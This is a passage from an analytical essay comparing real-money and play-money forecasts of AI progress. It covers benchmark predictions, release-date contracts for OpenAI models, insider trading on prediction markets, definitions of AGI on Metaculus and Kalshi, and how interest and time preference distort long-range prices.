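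| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than those of 2021, and two were almost exactly right. Some participants gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it. The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

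Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb, and that companies were working hard to do well on this benchmark in particular. But 88% was a very demanding forecast, because only 87% of the problems had been solved by any of the models Epoch AI had tested.

Several people known for expecting rapid AI progress also overestimated it on benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, members of the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* report that this mistake led to one member's worst result, on SWE-bench Verified, and two other members' worst results, on RE-Bench.

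Respondents' forecasts were less accurate on the survey's other questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges included that figure. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

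Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risks in cybersecurity, in biological and other weapons, and in acting autonomously. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. The resulting Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, even though two of the three forecasts were above 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public was more cautious. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey. Panellists don't bet their own money, but the Institute plans to identify the most accurate ones. In late 2025, the Institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. When the paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark earlier that year, the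 best model had solved none of the hard problems.

The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

This result is less impressive than it looks because, as a reader noted, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the previous four leaders had solved one. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If five models of that ability took the test independently, the chance of at least one scoring that high would be 22%. Because the forecast was about the highest score, one lucky result is enough to make it wrong, even if later attempts fail. The experts probably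 underestimated progress, but such a small test exaggerates how much.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The longest 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

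That was already above the public's forecast for December. The experts' median forecast was only 18 minutes higher, with almost eight months left.

Even forecasters who had done well before underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is a METR researcher's account of predictions she made in January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. She later decided that another prediction, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, had also failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that when she checked, the evidence was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

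### One medal at two prices

Among AI milestones, real-money and play-money forecasts differed most clearly on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A user commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* noted that "money markets" gave AI a 30% chance of gold, while Manifold gave it 70%. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* was also priced at 30 cents around April 2025.

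That July, OpenAI and Google both announced systems that had scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. If all the markets had been about the same event, Manifold's 70% would have had a Brier score of 0.09, and the real-money price of 30% would have had a score of 0.49.

But the forecasts were about different events. Manifold's rules required only reliable reports that an AI had reached a gold score within the human time limit. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the same conditions as the contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet.

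Polymarket's contract instead relied on two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to confirm the win. Kalshi also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, along with XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other competition. Polymarket's market attracted about $1 million in trades, and trading records in Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* show its "yes" contracts selling for a tenth of a cent near the end, although two companies had announced gold-level scores. If the real-money contracts resolved "no", as Polymarket's last prices imply, a forecast of 30% also scores 0.09, so the two crowds could have been equally accurate about the different questions they were answering.

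The wording also mattered on Manifold, where *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) resolved "no" because the successful models weren't available to the public before the competition.

The price on Manifold fell from 77% when the market had only 52 traders to around 40% by the time it had more than 300. Some traders pointed out that publicly available models were doing badly on similar tests. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says that prediction markets considered gold unlikely that year. The play-money traders therefore ended up making much the same mistake as the 2022 superforecasters, though a far smaller one.

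The result was also very close, as both systems solved five of the six problems and scored exactly the minimum for gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had warned that medals were an unreliable measure of progress, because the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are for people, and different problems may be hard for AI.

Few AI benchmark forecasts made at about the same date can be compared across different stakes. Of those covered here, only the Olympiad has a real-money price.

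| Milestone | Date of forecasts | Own money at risk | Cash prizes | Play money or points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold at the 2025 Olympiad | Same time, before the contest | 30% | None | Manifold: 70% | Gold-level scores, but the markets had different rules |
| Best MATH score by June 2023 | July–August 2022 | None | Hypermind: result within forecast range | Metaculus: result within forecast range | 69.6% |
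| Best MMLU score by June 2023 | July–August 2022 | None | Hypermind: result far above forecast range | Metaculus: result within forecast range | 86.4% |

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will allow another comparison, because it uses the same rules as a question in AI Digest's 2026 survey. This will compare play money with a leaderboard, however, so it won't test the effect of real money. At one point, Manifold's traders gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under four and a half months. Polymarket has a 2026 version of the Olympiad contract, but Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows only about $6,000 in trades, and the contract depends on the same two competitions as before.

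### Errors under the same reward

In most of the contests, forecasters overestimated some results and underestimated others. If rewards had caused these errors, contests with the same reward should have had similar errors.

| Reward | Forecasters expected too little | Forecasters expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cash prizes, Hypermind | MATH, MMLU, video recognition | Resistance to altered images |
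| Cash prizes, Metaculus | Benchmarks as a group | Computing power, number of papers |
| Rewards for accuracy and persuasion, 2022 tournament | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad gold | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Leaderboard, AI Digest | Cybench, OSWorld, AI revenue | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |

The errors depend more on the type of question than on how forecasters are rewarded. Forecasters paid by the hour, forecasters competing for prizes and experts in a tournament all underestimated progress in mathematics. Question writers may contribute to these underestimates by choosing benchmarks on which current systems do badly, where scores have the most room to rise suddenly. Developers then work to raise those scores, while nobody works in the same way to increase the number of papers or the public's concern.

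Who is forecasting also matters. AI Digest's respondents, who mostly expected AI to advance quickly, didn't consistently underestimate the results. Their median forecast was too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on the other two. Within that group, those who expected machines to match people at all work by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't significant.

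Real money might still have improved these forecasts. A trader with a large sum to gain might have checked how suddenly scores on older benchmarks had risen, or asked researchers what they were about to publish. Most prizes in these contests were too small to pay for much such work.

### Why AI questions fail together

One new model can make forecasts for several benchmarks wrong. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, raised the best scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with further training set the record on MATH, so forecasters who underestimated GPT-4 got both benchmarks wrong.

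Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progresses quickly next year. In a fast year, each of ten benchmarks has a 90% chance of passing some target, and in a slow year each has a 10% chance. The overall chance for each benchmark is 34%, so a forecaster who knows these probabilities should answer 34% for each one.

| | Fast year (30% chance) | Slow year (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets passed, on average | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
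| Average Brier score for answering 34% every time | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The same flawless forecaster looks incompetent in a year of fast progress and skilled in a year of slow progress. The correlation between any two of these outcomes is 0.6. By the formula used earlier for elections in different states, the ten questions are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to about 1.7.

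How much the 2022 tournament reveals about its participants depends on how closely its four AI results were linked. This comparison treats each group as a single forecaster, and its probabilities as the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all of them would happen, and the experts' forecasts imply a 2 in 1,000 chance, which is 65 times as high. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%, a ratio of less than four. The results favor the experts in both cases, but much less strongly if they were closely linked.

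Spreading questions over several years helps more than adding benchmarks. With the correlation in the example, fifty benchmarks in one year would count as fewer than two independent questions. Ten benchmarks a year for five years would count as about eight, as long as a surprise in one year didn't make a surprise in the next more likely.

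## Real-money contracts on AI companies and model releases

Traders rarely bet real money on benchmark results, but Polymarket and Kalshi offer many contracts on the companies that build AI models. Traders can bet on which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month, whether a model will be released by a certain date, or whether a company will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

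Real money should help more with questions about AI companies and model releases than with almost any other AI question, because somebody often knows the answer already. Staff at an AI company know the planned launch date and the new model's test scores. They can earn cash by trading on this knowledge on Polymarket, whereas a play-money site would offer them little more than points. Their Polymarket trades would push the price towards the truth before the company announces anything.

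### Two OpenAI releases

Polymarket usually offers a separate contract for each of several possible release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that the contract for a release by 30 June had been trading at about 95%, and that people traded $342,392 in the 24 hours around the launch. The contract for 30 April went from 98% to 100% within a day, according to *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026).

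Prices from a month or two before a release are a better test of real-money accuracy than prices that have already reached 98%. A price of 98% on an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004, which is almost perfect, but the question is easy by then and a play-money site would probably have scored just as well.

OpenAI's next large model, Astra, was harder to predict. The company revealed Astra's existence on 1 August 2026 and said six days later that it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) required the model to be "made available to the general public". In mid-August the contracts stood as follows.

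| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% | $63,225 |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% | $46,116 |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% | $13,473 |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% | $27,965 |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% | $10,639 |

Traders therefore thought the second half of September was the most likely time. By 19 August, the price for 15 September was about 59% and the price for 30 September about 72%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). Traders on Myriad, another prediction market, gave a 39% chance to a release between 31 August and 6 September.

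OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the rollout would begin on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. If that counted as a release to the general public by 15 September, the mid-August price of 40% had a Brier score of 0.36, and the price of 59% a few days later scored 0.17.

Most of the error was in the timing. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) treats a set of deadlines like this as a single forecast of the date. The price for the last deadline gives the chance that the event happens in that period, here 89%, and the other prices show how traders spread that 89% over time. Traders put 27 of those 89 points on the first half of September. Someone who knew only the 89% total, and assumed that an unreleased model was equally likely to come out on any day, would have put about 22 points there.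 The traders' prices contained only slightly more information about the date than that estimate.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Polymarket's contracts on wars and other conflicts. Only about an eighth of the information in those prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. AI releases may differ, since a company chooses its own launch date. If they don't, prices will be least informative about timing, which is what most release contracts are bets on.

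A play-money price for the same question would show whether Polymarket's traders knew more than people with no money at stake. But Asterisk found that the real-money exchanges shared too few questions with Manifold and Metaculus for a good comparison.

### Employees who trade

OpenAI fired an employee who used confidential company information to trade on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Its policies forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

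Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under the trader's wallet address, so anyone can follow an account without knowing who owns it. The flagged bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

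The largest case involving an AI company is about search data, not a model. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over Polymarket bets on who would be the most searched person of 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million using confidential data and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly bet against one person whose chances on Polymarket averaged about 85%, and bet on the musician d4vd, the eventual winner, when d4vd's chances were near zero. Spagnuolo's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

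Even with real money at stake, market prices can fail to reflect what insiders could know. In Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the employee had found the material with a tool available to all staff, and that betting on it was a serious breach of company policy. Many people at Google could therefore have known that the favourite was wrong, yet the price stayed at about 85%. Most of them probably never looked, or valued their jobs more than the profit.

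The alleged profit also suggests that Spagnuolo couldn't place most of his money at the best odds. If all his bets won, they cost $2.75 million and paid out about $3.95 million, so he paid an average of 70 cents for each dollar of payout. A bet against an 85% favourite should have cost about 15 cents for the same payout. He may have put most of his money on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, or pushed prices up as he bought.

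The exchanges have become stricter about insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in November 2025 that it was good for people to have an information advantage, but the company's website now prohibits insider trading, according to heise's *Insider Trading*. Kalshi also bans it and says it has opened 200 investigations. In one of them, Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos, the Associated Press (2026) reports.

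Prosecutors are relying on a legal theory that could easily cover trading on confidential knowledge of a model's launch date. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) says that the Google case extends the government's approach from state secrets to confidential corporate information. In October 2026, a federal court allowed a similar prosecution of a soldier to proceed and ruled that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) notes that the court left for trial the question of whether the contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that the law regulates.

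### How much trading is informed?

The Unusual Whales figures are leads for an investigation and don't estimate how common insider trading is. The company looked at each account's age, trading history and bet size, so a newcomer who bet a large sum and got lucky would look suspicious too. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, the owner of one wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again. The owner might have had inside information or just made a good guess. The method would also probably miss an employee who traded small amounts from an old account.

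Fan and colleagues used a more systematic method, but only on geopolitical contracts. They split each account's profit into the part earned by being right about whether an event would happen and the part earned by being right about when. Then they randomly reversed the direction of each account's trades 2,000 times to see how often luck alone could do as well. A small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from timing. But once they controlled for the current price, no group's trades helped to predict whether an event would happen within days.

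That result could mean that prices reflect what skilled traders know almost immediately, or that these traders know too little to make a difference. Another of the study's findings makes the first explanation hard to accept in full. One day before the first public report of 208 unscheduled events, such as military strikes, prices were on the right side of 50% only 56% of the time. They were on the right side for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance. Some people must have known about many of the strikes a day ahead, but prices often didn't reflect that knowledge.

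### Better prices, fewer traders

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, and so is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". He is clearly right about the immediate effect, since everyone else gets a better forecast if an employee who knows the launch date buys at 40 and pushes the price to 90.

The size of the improvement depends on when the employee trades. Suppose a 60-day contract trades at 40% until insiders push it to 90% for the last 40 hours. If the event happens, their trades improve the Brier score one day before the end from 0.36 to 0.01, but they improve the 60-day average only from 0.36 to 0.35. Such trades barely help a reader who wants to know next month's releases, and a study that compares platforms by their prices on the final day would greatly overstate the advantage of real money.

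Insiders can also make trading too expensive for everyone else. Suppose the public evidence supports a 40% chance of release by a deadline. A trader who offers to sell a contract that pays $1 for 41 cents makes a profit on average if no buyer knows more. But if one buyer in 20 is an employee who knows that the release is coming, each contract sold is worth 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43 cents on average, so the trader loses money. If one buyer in five is an employee, the trader has to ask for at least 52 cents. Prices then become less useful as forecasts, since nobody will sell near 40 cents. The ordinary traders whose losses reward the insiders may also stop trading.

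The companies have a different objection to trading by their employees, which holds even if the trades make prices more accurate. An employee who trades on a launch date reveals it to competitors and breaks a promise of confidentiality. Employees could also profit by betting on a delay they can cause, which would give them a reason to do their jobs badly.

Insiders matter less when the important facts are public. After the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", Polymarket's price on the company reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. A later edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* attributes the recovery partly to Anthropic's good chances in court and a narrow reading of what the designation banned. Play-money traders could have followed the same legal arguments.

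### Little money on AI

Most of the money on these exchanges is traded on subjects other than AI. Asterisk found that about 90% of Kalshi's trading was on sport, and over 80% of Polymarket's was on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Markets on which company would have the best AI model had attracted about $25 million in total. Other AI contracts were much smaller, according to figures from Struct, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*

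| Contract | Date of price | Price | Amount traded by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | June 2026 | 85% | $1.82 million |
| Anthropic's value when it sells shares to the public | November 2026 | 66% for $1.50–1.75 trillion | $319,365 |
| Release date of OpenAI's Astra | Mid-August 2026 | 40% by 15 September | $161,418 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | June 2026 | 12% | $78,000 |

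By comparison, one Polymarket market on how often Elon Musk would post on social media in a single week attracted $686,000.

With so little trading, even an OpenAI employee who knows the answer can't earn much for risking their job. More than two-thirds of the money on Astra's release had gone on the two August deadlines, and only $13,473 had been traded on the 15 September contract. Someone who knew that the model would be out by then could have made $1.50 for each dollar staked at 40 cents. Staking as much as had ever been traded on that contract would have earned about $20,000 if the price had stayed at 40 cents, but a bet that large would have raised the price and reduced the profit.

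Thin trading also makes a price hard to interpret. Polymarket showed a 7% chance that Anthropic's valuation would fall between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, but that was just the midpoint between the 11.1 cents a buyer had to pay for the contract and the 3.2 cents or so a seller could get. Buying a contract on every range would have cost almost $1.12, although at most one could pay out a dollar. Recorded volumes may also be too high. In the conflict markets that Fan and colleagues studied, 13.8% of the shares traded appeared to come from wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged.

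### What the contracts measure

A price can be accurate and still provide little information about what AI can do. Kalshi's contracts on the best AI of the week depend on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Asterisk points out that votes aren't an objective measure of performance and that a week is too short to help anyone make a decision. Rankings are also relative, so a company can take first place because its rival delayed a launch, even if no model has improved.

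Contracts on announcements measure capability even less directly. The AGI contract pays out if, by the end of 2026, OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI. OpenAI could announce this without having created AGI, or create it and say nothing. The rules give official information from OpenAI as the main source but also allow for a consensus of credible reporting, and ClearMarket notes that they don't specify which prevails if the two conflict. If an executive said in an interview that the company had "more or less" built AGI, newspapers might report this as an announcement while OpenAI denied that it was one. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, so a trader would have to forecast their vote as well as OpenAI's behaviour.

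Release dates depend on what a company decides to do with a model it already has. Astra existed by 1 August, but OpenAI held it back because it might be too good at hacking. Anyone who expected rapid progress and therefore bet on a release by 31 August would have been right about the progress but lost their money.

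## Questions on when general AI will arrive

Contracts on AI companies mostly settle within a few years, based on what a company announces or releases. People also forecast when AI will match human abilities, regardless of what any company says. These forecasts differ by years, but play-money and real-money sites also use different definitions, so a gap between their forecasts may not be due to the stakes.

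### Several meanings of general AI

Two Metaculus questions have attracted the most forecasters. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), written by a user called Anthony, has easier conditions than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which includes a physical task. Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
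|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd problems, which test what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
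| Mathematics or programming | Beat three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a model car from written instructions |

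Metaculus' easier question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". In that version, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions is enough to resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

Some of these conditions depend on more than ability. Developers train language models on text from the web, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT papers. A model could easily do well enough on the exam and still fail the condition because of its training data. The date may depend on whether someone builds and tests a system that fits the rules.

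The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The question was still open when that month ended. In the table, the dates in brackets are the quartiles, so forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before the range and a 25% chance to a date after it.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
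|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

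Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. The passing of time, rather than growing pessimism, could explain most of this shift. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before 9 January 2026. Once that date had passed, someone who left the rest of their forecast unchanged would have had 75 points of probability left, so their new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030. The later medians of June and August 2028 are both in this range, so forecasters needn't have seen any bad news. By October 2026, however, the Metaculus median was almost a year earlier than in July, so forecasters must have become more optimistic about AI progress.

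Forecasts on the same site don't always fit together. On Metaculus, the median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and the latest median forecast for the time from then to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before general AI, unless the only unmet requirement of the general AI question were a robot that can assemble a model car.

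Kalshi's contracts are about announcements, and one pays out if any company officially says it has achieved AGI. Claims of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems don't count, according to the rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?* from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contract. The contract's June 2026 price for an announcement before 2029 can be compared with the forecast quartiles Metaculus published that month for both definitions.

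| Event | Stake | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | Real money | 64% |
| Weakly general AI exists (Metaculus) | Points | A little over 50% |
| General AI exists (Metaculus) | Points | A little under 25% |

Metaculus's forecasts for its two definitions of general AI differ by about 30 percentage points, although the site and the scoring are the same. Kalshi's price is only about ten points above the closer forecast. That gap could come from the use of real money, but it could just as easily come from companies' enthusiasm for the word "AGI".

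Manifold has several markets on when AGI will arrive, with different definitions of it. *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which was at 15% in May 2026, loosely defines AGI as an AI that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems much as a person can. The creator of *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* has in mind an AI that could take over a remote worker's job, says passing a long Turing test might not be enough, and asked people not to trade until the definition was clear. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison from when Manifold's traders gave AGI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, found that predictions varied both between Manifold and Metaculus and with the criteria for settling the question.

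Some Manifold markets show an expected year, which is an average rather than a median. Forecasts of general AI have a long tail of late dates, which makes the average later than the median. For example, if someone thinks 2028, 2030, 2033, 2039 and 2052 are equally likely, the median is 2033 but the average is 2036. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, has shown an expected year of 2036. That could be consistent with Metaculus's June 2026 median of 2033. The Manifold market had only 23 traders.

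Having more traders hasn't guaranteed a sensible forecast. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which depends on a demanding Turing test, had about 1,100 traders and an expected year of 2031 in April 2025. By May 2026, the expected year was 2046. The market closes in 2050, so an average that late means traders put most of the probability near the end of the range. No other forecast here moved similarly, and the change probably reflects thin trading or a problem with the market more than a real change of opinion.

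### Ten years with the money tied up

Traders have little reason to correct a bad price when the settlement date is distant. Suppose a contract pays 100 in ten years if general AI has arrived by then. The exchange pays no interest on deposits, while a safe investment elsewhere pays 4% a year, which turns 34 into 50 over ten years. A trader who is sure the chance is 50% expects a payout of 50, so buying makes sense only below 34.

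Selling works the same way in reverse. The seller puts up 100 minus the price and has a 50% chance of ending with 100, so it makes sense to sell only above 66. At any price in between, the trader does better by leaving the money in the safe investment. The price could therefore stay at 40 or 60 for years even if everyone agreed that the chance is 50%.

The range of prices at which trading isn't worthwhile is 32 points wide whatever the trader believes, but it is lopsided for unlikely events. A trader sure that the chance is 5% would buy only below 3 and sell only above 36. The price can therefore be seven times too high, but only about two points too low, before correcting it becomes worthwhile.

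Interest on deposits narrows the range. If the exchange invests both sides' money at 3% a year and pays everything to the winner, the winning contract pays 134 after ten years instead of 100.

| Interest on deposits | Winning contract pays | Range without trades, if the chance is 50% | Range without trades, if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 34–66 | 3–36 |
| 2% | 122 | 41–59 | 4–22 |
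| 3% | 134 | 45–55 | 5–14 |
| 4% | 148 | None | None |

Kalshi began to pay interest on open positions in 2024, which should make its AGI contracts more accurate. But how much it helps depends on what else traders could do with the money. If a trader expects to earn 8% a year from shares, 4% interest on a position still leaves a wide range of wrong prices that aren't worth correcting.

Play money can't earn bank interest, but it has the same problem because traders could use it to bet on other questions. A skilled Manifold trader who can make 20% a year on short markets and thinks there is a 50% chance of general AI within ten years would buy only below 8% and sell only above 92%. This may be why an expected year of 2046 persisted on Manifold even though many users presumably thought it absurd.

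These figures are for traders who hold their contracts to the end. Someone who buys at 40 would make a good profit by selling at 50 within a year, but that is a bet that other traders will change their minds, and they could take much longer to do so. The range also shifts a little if "yes" contracts pay as soon as the event happens, because buyers may not have to wait the full ten years.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled how the time to settlement affects prices and tested the model on a large set of past trades. Prices were reasonably well calibrated when settlement was close. For distant events, likely outcomes were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, as the example above suggests. Traders could profit from these errors only by accepting a low return while they waited.

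### If a win is worth little

Unlike a bet on an election, a bet on general AI has the problem that many people expect the event itself to change how much money is worth to them. An extra $1,000 won't matter much if AI makes everyone rich, and nobody will be able to collect it if AI kills everyone.

Suppose every trader in a market thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI will arrive, but would value a dollar only a fifth as much if it did. A contract that pays $100 if general AI arrives would settle at about $17, because a buyer would risk 17 ordinary dollars to win 83 that are worth about 17 to them. That price is far below the $50 that matches the traders' beliefs. The price can also be too high. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI would have more use for money if it arrives, and might buy "yes" contracts as insurance. If a dollar were worth twice as much to traders in that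 world, the price would settle at about $67.

Forecasting for points, like betting money, doesn't reward honest answers about human extinction. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. Metaculus can score the question only if people survive, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% still gets the best possible score by answering close to zero. The 168 people who answered may have answered sincerely anyway.

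### Points that arrive early

A question about whether something will happen by a given date can settle early only if it happens. If the question is whether something will happen before 2030 and it happens in 2027, forecasters get their scores in 2027, but if it doesn't happen, they have to wait until 2030. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to report too high a probability, even under a proper scoring rule.

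Suppose a question runs for two years, and let r be how much more a forecaster values a score after one year than the same score after two. For the Brier score, the best answer is

(true chance + early chance × r) ÷ (1 + early chance × r)

where the early chance is the probability that the event happens in the first year. Someone who gives the event a 20% chance in each year has a true forecast of 40%. If they value early scores 10% more, their best answer is 41%. If they value them 50% more, it is 45%. The forecaster's error matters more to them if the event happens early, so they protect themselves against that error by raising their answer.

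Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for questions about when something will happen, using a score that averages the Brier scores for every possible deadline. For example, a forecaster might think that general AI will arrive within the next ten years, with every day equally likely.

| Forecaster's discount rate per year | Reported chance within five years | Reported median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.0 years |
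| 4% | 55% | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 62% | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 73% | 2.8 years |

To see if forecasters do this, Hoga and Lehmann used Metaculus records up to August 2024. They compared 775 questions whose answers could come only on a scheduled date, such as an election, with 798 questions on events that could happen at any time before a deadline. 202 forecasters had made enough predictions of both types to let them compare each person's answers across the two. They also weighted the forecasts so that both sets of questions had a similar mix of topics.

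Forecasts on scheduled events were almost perfectly calibrated, while forecasts on unscheduled ones were too high. When forecasters said 25%, about 23% of the scheduled events happened, but only 17% of the unscheduled ones did. In the fitted model, events that happen 70% of the time get an average forecast of about 70% if they are scheduled and 79% if they could happen at any time.

This is good evidence that people overestimate how likely unscheduled events are, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. For impatience to raise an honest forecast of 70% to 79%, a forecaster would have to value early points at least 60% more than points at the deadline. The typical forecast in the data was only 118 days ahead, so that would be extraordinary impatience, especially for points that can't buy anything. Hoga and Lehmann instead think the data understate the problem, because people like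 to be honest and may not notice they could gain by exaggerating.

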